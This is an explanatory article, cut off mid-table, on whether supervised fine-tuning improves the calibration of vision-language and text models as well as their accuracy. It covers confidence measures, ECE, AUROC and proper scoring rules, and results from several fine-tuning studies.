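# Does Fine-Tuning Improve Calibration as Well as Accuracy in Large Vision-Language Models?

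## Accuracy, confidence and calibration in vision-language models

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text and returns an answer or a label. Developers train such models on very large collections of images and text. Users then often fine-tune them, which means training them further on a small set of labelled examples from their own field, such as chest X-rays or satellite photographs. Fine-tuning usually raises accuracy, the share of questions that the model answers correctly. Users can also obtain the model's confidence in each answer, a number between 0 and 1 that they read as the probability that the answer is right. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that, for example, about 80% of answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Fine-tuning could improve accuracy and leave calibration better, worse or unchanged,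 and published results conflict.

### Two kinds of model

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical design for a large vision-language model (LVLM), with three parts: a vision encoder, a small network called the merger, and a language model. The vision encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors, lists of numbers that each describe one patch of the picture. The merger compresses every two-by-two block of these into a single vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, the image vectors join the question's vectors in the language model's input, and the model processes both in the same way. The language model then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

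A CLIP-type model generates no text and only scores how well an image matches each of several labels. The name comes from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and training pushes the vector for an image towards the vector for its own caption and away from the others. To classify a picture, the user writes one short text per label, such as "a photo of a dog". The text encoder turns label $i$ into a vector $w_i$, the image encoder turns the picture $x$ into a vector $f$, and the model converts their cosine similarities into probabilities over $K$ labels:

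$$p(i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(w_i, f)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(\cos(w_j, f)/\tau)}$$

The model predicts the label with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The parameter $\tau$, which the model learns in training, controls how much a small difference in similarity changes the probabilities. With $\tau$ at 0.01, the smallest value that Radford and colleagues allowed, similarities of 0.28 and 0.25 for two labels become probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05.

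Some LVLMs contain a CLIP encoder. LLaVA-1.5, for instance, connects one directly to a language model (*Counting Circuits*, 2026). But LLaVA-1.5's confidence comes from the language model's output, not from the formula above, so findings about CLIP's calibration may not hold for LLaVA.

### Fine-tuning on a small labelled set

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues a model's training on inputs paired with correct answers. For an LVLM the input $x$ is an image with a question, and the target $y$ is the text of the right answer. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the objective for text models as

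$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\Phi$ stands for the model's weights and $y_t$ for the $t$-th token of the correct answer. Maximising this sum is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss. Suppose the correct answer is the single letter B. If the model gives B a probability of 0.6, the loss on that example is −ln 0.6, or 0.51; at 0.9 it is 0.11. B was the model's first choice in both cases, so accuracy has not moved, yet the loss has fallen a good deal. SFT therefore acts on confidence directly as well as through the number of right answers.

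Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps them all fixed and trains small added matrices. LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W_0$, which has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, with $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. For a square matrix of side 4,096 and $r = 16$, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the original model.

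How closely LoRA matches full fine-tuning depends on the amount of data. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in text-only models on small and medium-sized datasets. For SFT, though, it measured performance by log loss, which combines accuracy and confidence, so two models with the same log loss can still differ in calibration.

Prompt tuning changes even less of the model. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) applied it to CLIP under the name CoOp, replacing the hand-written words "a photo of a" with trainable vectors (by default 16, of 512 numbers each) placed before the class name. Training minimises cross-entropy over the labels and leaves both encoders unchanged, so each picture's vector stays the same and only the label vectors change.

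What counts as a small training set varies widely in this literature. Zhou and colleagues trained on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 images per class, so a task with ten classes needed at most 160 labelled images. With 16 per class, accuracy over eleven datasets rose by about 15 percentage points on average compared with hand-written prompts, and by more than 45 points on a set of satellite photographs. Work on LVLMs can use far more examples. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B for three passes over 7,765 medical questions about images, 1,793 from VQA-RAD and 5,972 from SLAKE. This is still a tiny amount compared with the data used to train the model before release.

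### Three ways to read confidence from one answer

Suppose an LVLM receives a chest X-ray and the question "Which finding does this image show?" The options are A, a collapsed lung; B, fluid around the lung; C, an enlarged heart; and D, no abnormality. *ReXVQA* (2025), a large benchmark of chest X-ray questions, uses this four-option format. The model answers B. Researchers have three common ways to assign a confidence to that answer. The numbers below are invented to illustrate them.

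**Answer probability** is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to its answer tokens. If the first token has probability 0.08 for A, 0.72 for B, 0.15 for C and 0.05 for D, the confidence in B is 0.72. For an answer of several tokens, the confidence is the product of the token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that researchers often take the $T$-th root of this product, where $T$ is the number of tokens, to compare answers of different lengths. For yes-or-no questions, *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) uses the probability of "Yes" as the confidence when the model answers yes, and one minus that probability when it answers no. Reading confidence from the first token fails if that token is not part of the answer. The same study excluded DeepSeek-R1-7B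 from its calibration analysis because the model's output opens with a reasoning trace.

**Stated confidence** is whatever the model writes when a user asks how sure it is. A typical prompt, from *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026), a study of medical LVLMs, repeats the question and the proposed answer, then asks how likely the answer is to be correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100. If the model writes 90, its stated confidence is 0.90. The reply can change with the wording of the request, and the study also tests averaging the replies to four wordings. Stated confidence requires no access to the model's internal probabilities, and it is the only one of the three that an ordinary chatbot user is likely to see.

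**Sample agreement** is the share of repeated answers that match. In *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, Ding, Ni and Bi (2025) generated one answer with random sampling switched off, then ten more with it switched on. They used a small language model to judge which of the ten meant the same as the first. If six of the ten match the first, the confidence is 0.6. This method requires eleven answers per question instead of one.

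The same answer can therefore have a confidence of 0.72, 0.90 or 0.60, depending on how confidence is measured, and a result for one kind need not hold for the others. The gap between 0.72 and 0.60 could be due to chance, because if the model outputs only a letter and sampling follows its probabilities exactly, agreement with B will average 0.72 over many samples. Larger differences can arise when the model reasons at length before answering or replies in free text. CLIP-type models write nothing and return the same scores each time, so their only confidence is the label probability, which corresponds to answer probability in an LVLM.

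### Defining and measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. Let $Y$ be the true answer, $\hat{Y}$ the model's answer and $\hat{P}$ its confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated if

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

If a model is calibrated, we should expect 80 of every 100 answers it gives with confidence 0.8 to be right. The model is overconfident at that level if only 65 are right, and underconfident if 95 are. Calibration is defined over a population of questions, so a single answer can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. A model can also be calibrated on one hospital's X-rays and badly miscalibrated on another's.

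With a finite test set, few answers share exactly the same confidence, so researchers group answers with similar confidence into bins. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only three or four answers.

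Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ the number of answers in bin $m$, and $n$ the total. Take ten answers and two bins:

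| Bin | Confidence of right answers | Confidence of wrong answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.40, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.40 | 0.40 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.10 |
| above 0.5 | 0.80, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.70, 0.90 | 0.85 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0.18 |

The first bin holds four of the ten answers and the second holds six, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.183 = 0.15. The model is underconfident in the lower bin and overconfident in the upper one. If all ten answers had gone into a single bin, with mean confidence 0.67 and accuracy 0.60, the two errors would have partly cancelled and the ECE would have been 0.07. The ECE therefore depends on the choice of bins. A common choice is ten bins of equal width, as in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. A rise in accuracy can also lower ECE without any change in the confidence values.

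Two other measures appear throughout the literature. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

where $c^{+}$ is the confidence of the right answer and $c^{-}$ that of the wrong one. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness:

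$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the confidence of answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. For the Brier score, lower is better.

The ten answers in the table have an AUROC of 0.71 and a Brier score of 0.22. If the model gave the same answers but attached a confidence of 0.6 to every one, its ECE would drop from 0.15 to zero, since six of the ten are right. But its AUROC would fall to 0.5 and its Brier score would worsen to 0.24, because the confidence would no longer help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A lower ECE on its own is therefore weak evidence that confidence has become more useful.

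It is also worth checking what a reported AUROC measures, because it can measure diagnostic skill rather than how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, for example, uses AUROC to measure how well the probability of "Yes" separates questions whose true answer is yes from those whose true answer is no.

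### Two models that are both right 90% of the time

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that two models with 90% accuracy are not interchangeable if only one of them gives lower confidence to its errors. In an invented example, two models each answer 100 questions and get 90 right. The first gives 80 answers a confidence of 0.975 and gets 78 of them right, and it gives the other 20 a confidence of 0.60 and gets 12 right. The second gives all 100 answers a confidence of 0.99.

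| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Errors found by checking 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: 0.975 or 0.60 | 90% | 0 | 0.83 | 0.068 | 8 of 10 |
| Second: always 0.99 | 90% | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.098 | about 2 of 10 |
| Second, lowered to 0.90 | 90% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.090 | about 2 of 10 |

A radiologist with time to check 20 answers would find eight of the ten errors by checking the first model's 20 least confident answers. With the second model, the radiologist could do no better than checking 20 at random, which would find two errors on average.

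Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute the difference between two such models to calibration, but the last row of the table suggests this is not quite right. Lowering the second model's confidence to 0.90 makes it perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the radiologist. Confidence helps the radiologist only if it differs between right and wrong answers, which AUROC measures and ECE does not.

### Why confidence matters in use

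Many proposed systems use confidence to decide which answers go to a human. Guo and colleagues gave the example of automated health care, where a doctor should take over when the network's confidence in a diagnosis is low. The simplest systems accept every answer whose confidence reaches a threshold and refer the rest.

Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, tested this arrangement using the stated confidence of eight LVLMs. They showed the models 1,206 brain MRI slices from 150 patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 2,682 slices from 100 healthy volunteers, and asked whether each slice showed a tumour or gross abnormality. They tried every possible threshold for each model. On the glioma patients, no threshold kept the error rate among any model's accepted answers to 5% or less, even though the researchers chose the thresholds knowing the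 correct answers. When they allowed 10% errors, they could accept Gemma-4-12B's answers on 24.4% of the slices, but no other model's on more than 2.5%.

The models were overconfident. MedGemma-4B, a medical fine-tune of a general model, stated an average confidence of 0.95, while its reported error rates imply that it was right on only about 54% of the glioma patients' slices. However, the thresholds failed because the models' confidences did not reliably rank correct answers above wrong ones. Over both groups of people, Gemma-4-12B had a mean confidence of 0.969 when it correctly reported a tumour and 0.970 when it wrongly reported one. As Sabbaghziarani and colleagues note, rescaling the confidences without changing their order leaves the possible sets of accepted answers unchanged. The reference labels came from outlines that also mark changes due to treatment, so a few of the counted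 errors may be arguable, but the models were wrong so often that this seems unlikely to bring them within the 5% target.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration. The MRI results suggest that their relative usefulness depends on who sets the confidence threshold and how. A clinic that chooses its threshold by testing the model on its own labelled cases needs confidence scores that rank answers well, but their exact values matter little. A doctor who acts on a displayed confidence of 95% needs that figure to be well calibrated, as does anyone who sets a threshold of 0.95 in advance because one error in twenty seems tolerable.

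Developers rarely publish calibration figures for their models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports for recent releases in nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The reports covered dozens of capability and safety benchmarks, but none gave a calibration result. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 included one, but the reports for later releases did not. They describe their review as illustrative rather than complete, and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases. Still, a team that fine-tunes one of these models will probably have to measure its calibration before training as well as after, because the developer's report gives no starting figure.

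## The view that supervised fine-tuning improves calibration

The argument for this view is that SFT minimises cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when the probability a model gives to each answer equals the chance that the answer is right. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) make this argument for text-only language models in *Know When You're Wrong* and test it on one of them. Most of the controlled evidence for the view comes from text-only models rather than LVLMs.

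### Why minimising cross-entropy should calibrate a model

Take a large group of two-option questions that a model can't tell apart, and suppose that the right answer is B for 70% of them and A for the rest. If the model gives B the probability $q$ every time, its average loss is $-0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1-q)$:

| Probability given to B | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 1.39 |

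The loss is lowest when the predicted probability is 0.70, the true frequency. Accuracy is 70% at every predicted probability above 0.5, so an objective that only counted right answers would score 0.70 and 0.99 the same.

Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule. Under such a loss, a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probability. Some natural-looking losses are not proper. If the loss were one minus the probability the model assigns to the right answer, the average in this example would be $0.7 - 0.4q$, which is lowest at $q = 1$. Training would then push the model towards certainty on questions it gets wrong 30% of the time.

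The general argument has the same form. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the true probability that $y$ is the right answer to question $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the model's probability. The expected cross-entropy splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_x\left[H(P(\cdot \mid x))\right] + \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}(P(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x))\right]$$

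The first part, the entropy $H$, measures how unpredictable the right answers are and does not depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Because the entropy is fixed, minimising cross-entropy is the same as minimising the divergence. In the example, the entropy is 0.61, and the divergence at $q = 0.90$ adds another 0.15.

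Once the probabilities match, the model is calibrated, because an answer given with confidence 0.8 has an 80% chance of being right, and the same holds at every other confidence level.

Fine-tuning can improve calibration without reaching the exact minimum of the loss. Suppose the model's answers with confidence 0.9 are right only 70% of the time. Lowering those confidences to 0.7 would reduce the loss, so further training on enough data should lower them if the model's weights allow it.

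The argument applies to token probabilities. If the answer is a single letter, the probability of the token is the probability of the answer, but a free-text answer can be worded in many ways, and cross-entropy fits the probability of particular wordings. The argument does not apply to stated confidence, because ordinary fine-tuning data contain no statements of confidence for a model to learn from.

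### What the argument requires

Xie and colleagues add the condition that the training data must represent the task people will use the model for. There must also be enough data, and the model must not overfit, which means fitting details of the training examples that do not carry over to new ones. These conditions matter because SFT minimises the average loss over the training examples, not over all possible questions.

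Overfitting is the clearest threat from a small training set. Suppose the set holds 500 questions of the kind described above, 350 with the answer B and 150 with the answer A. A model that can't tell them apart does best by giving B a probability of 0.7. But even LoRA trains far more parameters than there are questions here, so the model can memorise each question's label and bring the training loss close to zero by giving each one a probability near 1. The model that minimises the training loss would then be badly overconfident on new questions, nearly certain of its answers but right at most 70% of the time.

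A small training set also gives poor estimates of frequency, even without memorisation. If it has only 20 questions of a certain kind, and B is the true answer 70% of the time, the number labelled B will usually be between 10 and 18, so the estimated probability of B could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9.

How representative a dataset is depends less on its size than on how the examples were collected. Five hundred X-rays from a single hospital may not represent all the hospitals that will use the model. Five hundred drawn at random from all of those hospitals are representative on average, although a finding that occurs in one X-ray in 200 will turn up only two or three times.

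*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that calibration can worsen as fine-tuning continues, even while accuracy improves. Between early and later steps of fine-tuning, the accuracy of the text-only model Llama3-8B rose from 93.00% to 93.40%, while its ECE rose from 2.82 to 6.33 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B-Base, accuracy rose from 95.30% to 96.70% and ECE from 2.37 to 3.14 percentage points. Choosing when to stop training by accuracy would therefore have selected the worse-calibrated version of each model.

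### Three text models fine-tuned on 500 examples

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, used training sets small enough that these conditions might not hold. They fine-tuned text-only Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights separately on two tasks, with 500 training examples for each task. One was CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The other was OpenAI Moderation, in which the model labels a message safe or unsafe.

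Yaldiz and colleagues trained each model using LoRA with rank 16, making five passes over the data in batches of 32, or about 80 updates in all. They trained it to output a single token, the correct letter or label, and measured its confidence as the probability of the token it chose. They then tested each model on held-out examples from its own dataset and on a related dataset it had not trained on, either OpenBookQA (multiple-choice science questions) or XSTest (messages to label as safe or unsafe).

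| Test set | Model | Accuracy, % | ECE, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 1.7B | 67.49 → 68.55 | 29.91 → 7.36 |
| | 4B | 76.97 → 79.12 | 20.96 → 8.81 |
| | 8B | 80.51 → 81.33 | 16.78 → 5.96 |
| OpenBookQA (not trained on) | 1.7B | 78.80 → 79.20 | 18.97 → 4.60 |
| | 4B | 88.40 → 89.80 | 10.67 → 4.76 |
| | 8B | 91.60 → 91.80 | 7.22 → 4.29 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1.7B | 82.20 → 83.73 | 16.17 → 3.52 |
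| | 4B | 74.07 → 87.54 | 24.29 → 5.26 |
| | 8B | 81.78 → 88.08 | 17.33 → 3.91 |
| XSTest (not trained on) | 1.7B | 74.89 → 76.00 | 22.97 → 11.93 |
| | 4B | 80.89 → 86.22 | 18.18 → 8.26 |
| | 8B | 83.56 → 86.78 | 15.45 → 6.84 |

ECE fell after supervised fine-tuning in all twelve comparisons. The 1.7B model's result on CommonsenseQA is the most telling, because its ECE fell by more than 22 points while its accuracy rose by only one. Its average confidence was about 0.97 before fine-tuning, since nearly all of its confidence values were close to 1. Afterwards the average was at most 0.76, because average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE. GRPO on the same examples generally raised accuracy more, but left most confidence values near 1.

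The 4B model's result on OpenAI Moderation is harder to interpret. Its accuracy rose by more than 13 points, which would have closed much of the gap between confidence and accuracy even if its confidence had not changed.

In a later version of the paper, Yaldiz and colleagues added AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, for the two moderation datasets. On OpenAI Moderation, it rose for all three models, from 0.67–0.72 to 0.78–0.84. On XSTest, it rose for the two larger models but fell slightly for the 1.7B model, from 0.69 to 0.66, even though that model's ECE almost halved.

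Two features of the design weaken these results. First, Yaldiz and colleagues used performance on the test set to choose which checkpoint (saved version of the model) to report. That choice could easily explain an accuracy gain of one point, but not a 22-point fall in ECE. Even so, it may have protected the models from overfitting in a way that ordinary users can't copy. A team with only 500 labelled examples would have to hold some of them back to decide when to stop training.

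Second, the figures for the original models may not be comparable with those for the SFT models, which answer without reasoning. For the two commonsense datasets, Yaldiz and colleagues list one prompt that asks for reasoning and one that does not, but they do not say which they used for the original models. The choice matters because a model's answer token mostly repeats the conclusion of any reasoning before it. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning that led to a different answer, the model switched to that answer at least 92% of the time, still with a confidence close to 1. If the original models reasoned first, some of the fall in ECE came from leaving the reasoning out.

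The moderation results do not remove this doubt. Yaldiz and colleagues used a single prompt for those datasets, instructing the models to give only the label. But they also ran the replacement test on moderation data, so the models must have been able to produce reasoning under that prompt too.

### One text model fine-tuned on seven tasks

Xie and colleagues used far more data, fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Instruct, also text-only, on 35,000 examples, 5,000 from each of seven tasks. They trained for 1,600 updates of 32 examples each, which is fewer than two passes over the data. Overfitting was therefore much less of a danger than with 500 examples and five passes, which makes the study a good test of the theory but a poor guide to fine-tuning on a small set.

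Four of the tasks have a fixed list of answers: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), CommonsenseQA, AG News (sorting articles by subject) and HellaSwag (choosing the best ending for a text). For these, the confidence is the probability of the chosen answer divided by the total probability of all permitted answers. For example, if "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" has probability 0.2, the confidence in "yes" is 0.75.

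The other tasks, GSM8K (school mathematics) and TriviaQA (general knowledge), have open-ended answers. The researchers used TriviaQA both with and without supporting documents. For these tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and calculated the confidence from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" in the same way.

| Task | Accuracy, % | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 84.40 → 89.33 | 0.817 → 0.839 | 0.149 → 0.013 |
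| CommonsenseQA | 78.21 → 83.54 | 0.803 → 0.847 | 0.196 → 0.014 |
| AG News | 85.63 → 90.42 | 0.750 → 0.842 | 0.132 → 0.022 |
| HellaSwag | 79.64 → 91.34 | 0.809 → 0.898 | 0.182 → 0.040 |
| GSM8K | 92.49 → 94.62 | 0.773 → 0.897 | 0.069 → 0.030 |
| TriviaQA, no documents | 54.21 → 52.52 | 0.829 → 0.908 | 0.255 → 0.050 |
| TriviaQA, with documents | 72.71 → 72.25 | 0.863 → 0.924 | 0.158 → 0.066 |
| Average | 78.18 → 82.00 | 0.806 → 0.879 | 0.163 → 0.034 |

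ECE fell and AUROC rose on every task. GRPO on the same data reduced average ECE only to 0.135. The two TriviaQA results best separate calibration from accuracy, because accuracy fell slightly on both while ECE fell by more than half.

Before fine-tuning, confidence on TriviaQA without documents was too low for some answers and too high for others. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers by confidence into ten equal groups. In the lowest group, average confidence was 0.000, yet 16.5% of the answers were right. In the fourth group, average confidence was 0.977, but only 34% were right. After fine-tuning, average confidence in the lowest group was 0.119 and 5% of the answers were right, while in the fourth group average confidence was 0.312 and 23% were right. Fine-tuning raised confidence where it was too low and lowered it where it was too high, as the scoring argument predicts.

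However, for the TriviaQA results, Xie and colleagues also trained the yes-or-no judgement from which they read the model's confidence. They mixed right and wrong answers that the model had generated for GSM8K and TriviaQA, and trained it to tell them apart. For that judgement, cross-entropy is a proper score for correctness itself, so the theory applies directly. Ordinary SFT on correct answers alone gives the model no such examples. The TriviaQA results therefore show that calibration can improve while accuracy falls, but not that this would happen under ordinary SFT.

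The four tasks with fixed answers do not have this problem, because their confidence comes from the answer itself. Their average ECE fell from 0.165 to 0.022, while their average accuracy rose by 6.7 points. The rise in accuracy could account for a little under half of the fall in ECE, and the rest must come from a change in the confidence values. On HellaSwag, this change went slightly too far, and the fine-tuned model was underconfident in all ten groups.

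These results also reduce the doubt about reasoning in Yaldiz and colleagues' study. Xie and colleagues read confidence on CommonsenseQA directly from the answer labels, with no reasoning beforehand, and found an ECE of 0.196 for the original model. Yaldiz and colleagues reported 0.210 for their original 4B model. The two groups may have used different releases of Qwen3-4B, and they calculated confidence slightly differently. Still, the similar figures suggest that Qwen3-4B is highly overconfident on this dataset even when it answers immediately, so a missing reasoning step probably doesn't explain most of the improvement.

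### Starting models that leave less to correct

Both studies began with very poorly calibrated models. On CommonsenseQA, the second-lowest of Xie and colleagues' ten groups had an average confidence of 0.994 before fine-tuning, but only 52% of its answers were right. Xie and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to reinforcement learning, the last stage of training for most current models, and recommend a round of SFT afterwards to restore calibration. On that account, how much SFT helps depends on how much miscalibration reinforcement learning caused.

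Some models start out much better calibrated. Xie and colleagues also measured GLM-4-9B, another text-only model, without fine-tuning it, and found an ECE of 0.025 on CommonsenseQA and 0.016 on HellaSwag. None of Yaldiz and colleagues' fine-tuned models had an ECE below 0.059 on CommonsenseQA, so SFT on 500 examples could well have made GLM-4-9B's calibration worse.

*LLM-as-Jev* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.057 for the newer Qwen3.5-4B on a benchmark of 231 text decisions, again without fine-tuning. A fine-tuned system built on the same model had an ECE of 0.070, even after a separate step to correct its confidence. With only 231 items, the difference is too small to count against fine-tuning, but the results show no sign of a gain either.

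*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) provides a clearer counterexample, using the text-only Qwen3-14B. With four worked examples in its prompt, the original model had 76.7% accuracy and an ECE of 9.07 percentage points. Standard LoRA raised accuracy to 80.0% but also raised ECE to 11.26. The starting ECE alone does not determine whether fine-tuning improves calibration, since Yaldiz and colleagues' 8B model began with an ECE of only 7.22 on OpenBookQA and still improved to 4.29. But a proper scoring rule only pulls confidence towards the frequencies in the training data. If the original model's confidence is already close to the true frequencies, errors from a small training set can outweigh any remaining improvement.

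### Evidence from vision-language models

No published study appears to repeat either design on a current LVLM that answers questions about images. The nearest match, *From Text Decisions to Pixels* (Zhou, Yang and Zhao, 2026), uses image classification. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the LVLM Qwen3.5-2B with LoRA and cross-entropy on three datasets at once, using 64 images per class and 3,648 images in total. The model received an image with a lettered list of classes, and its confidence was the probability of the chosen letter relative to the other listed letters. They chose the checkpoint on separate development images, which avoids one weakness of Yaldiz and colleagues' study.

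On Oxford-IIIT Pets, which has 37 breeds of cat and dog, accuracy rose from 60% to 92% and ECE fell from 0.137 to 0.029. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of everyday objects, accuracy rose from 96% to 97% and ECE fell from 0.0148 to 0.0095, leaving little room for further improvement in either. The fine-tuned figures come from a single training run.

The Pets result differs from the text-only ones because confidence rose after fine-tuning, whereas in Yaldiz and colleagues' 1.7B model it fell sharply. An ECE of 0.137 means that the original model's average confidence was at most 0.74. After fine-tuning it was at least 0.89. If confidence had not changed while accuracy rose to 92%, the model would have been underconfident by at least 0.18. This is good evidence that cross-entropy makes an LVLM's confidence follow its accuracy upwards as well as downwards, at least for single-letter answers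 on the kinds of image in the training set.

Zhou, Yang and Zhao also tested the model on DTD, a set of 47 textures that were not among its training classes, so the training data did not represent the task. Accuracy rose from 46% to 58% and log loss fell from 2.70 to 1.93, but ECE rose slightly, from 0.191 to 0.204. Log loss also reflects accuracy, so it could fall even if calibration did not improve.

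In *Refine and Align*, Pandey, Bardhan and colleagues (2025) report larger falls in ECE for an LVLM on questions about images. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B and took its confidence from its token probabilities. ECE fell from 0.375 to 0.178 on yes-or-no radiology questions from VQA-RAD, and from about 0.40 to 0.23 on school science questions from ScienceQA. But they used focal loss instead of plain cross-entropy. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy on each example by $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer, so examples that the model already gets right with high confidence add very little to the loss.

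Focal loss is not a strictly proper scoring rule, although Pandey and colleagues describe it as one. In the example where B is right 70% of the time, this version of focal loss is lowest when the model gives B a probability of about 0.58. It therefore pulls confidence below the true frequency, which is useful for an overconfident model but differs from the mechanism in the cross-entropy argument. Their results show that a form of SFT can improve an LVLM's calibration, but not how plain cross-entropy would have affected it.

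Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), however, suggest in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* that SFT on medical data may harm calibration. They asked four models to state their confidence on 1,179 medical questions with fixed answers. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, had an average ECE of 0.443, compared with 0.327 for LLaVA-NeXT and 0.277 for Molmo, both general models.

Their comparison can't establish this, because the models differ in much more than medical fine-tuning, and none was tested both before and after it. MedVLM-R1, a medical model trained with GRPO, had the lowest ECE of the four, 0.256. The result also doesn't contradict the scoring argument, which is about the probabilities of answer tokens, not the confidence a model states in words.

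## The view that fine-tuning makes models overconfident

Many researchers treat overconfidence as the normal result of fine-tuning. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the task-specific fine-tuning of text models as "notoriously plagued by overconfidence", and *Bayesian-LoRA* links the problem to small datasets. The arguments for and against this view both start from the cross-entropy loss, but the argument for it is based on what happens once a model answers all its training examples correctly. The main experiments used text-only models and image classifiers, not LVLMs.

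### Rising confidence with unchanged answers

Take a model that chooses between two answers. It computes a raw score for each, and the margin $z$ is the score of the answer it chooses minus the score of the other. Its confidence is

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

so a margin of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88 and a margin of 6 gives 0.998. Multiplying every score by 3 turns the first margin into the second. The answer with the higher score still has the higher score, so the model chooses the same answer as before, only with much more confidence.

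Cross-entropy rewards this kind of growth. For training example $i$, let $m_i$ be the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one, so that $m_i$ is positive when the model is right. If a factor $s$ multiplies all the scores, the average loss over $n$ examples and its slope are

$$L(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\left(1 + e^{-s m_i}\right), \qquad \frac{dL}{ds} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{m_i}{1 + e^{s m_i}}$$

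If every $m_i$ is positive, the slope is negative at every value of $s$, so the loss keeps falling as the scores grow and never reaches a minimum. But if even one answer is wrong, its loss rises roughly in proportion to $s$, while the remaining gains on the right answers shrink towards zero. Beyond some point, larger scores therefore increase the total loss.

Suppose that all the margins are 2, that the model gets every training question right, and that it gets 88% of new questions right:

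| | Margin 2 | Margin 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| Accuracy on training questions | 100% | 100% |
| Loss on training questions | 0.127 | 0.002 |
| Accuracy on new questions | 88% | 88% |
| ECE on new questions | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Loss on new questions | 0.37 | 0.72 |

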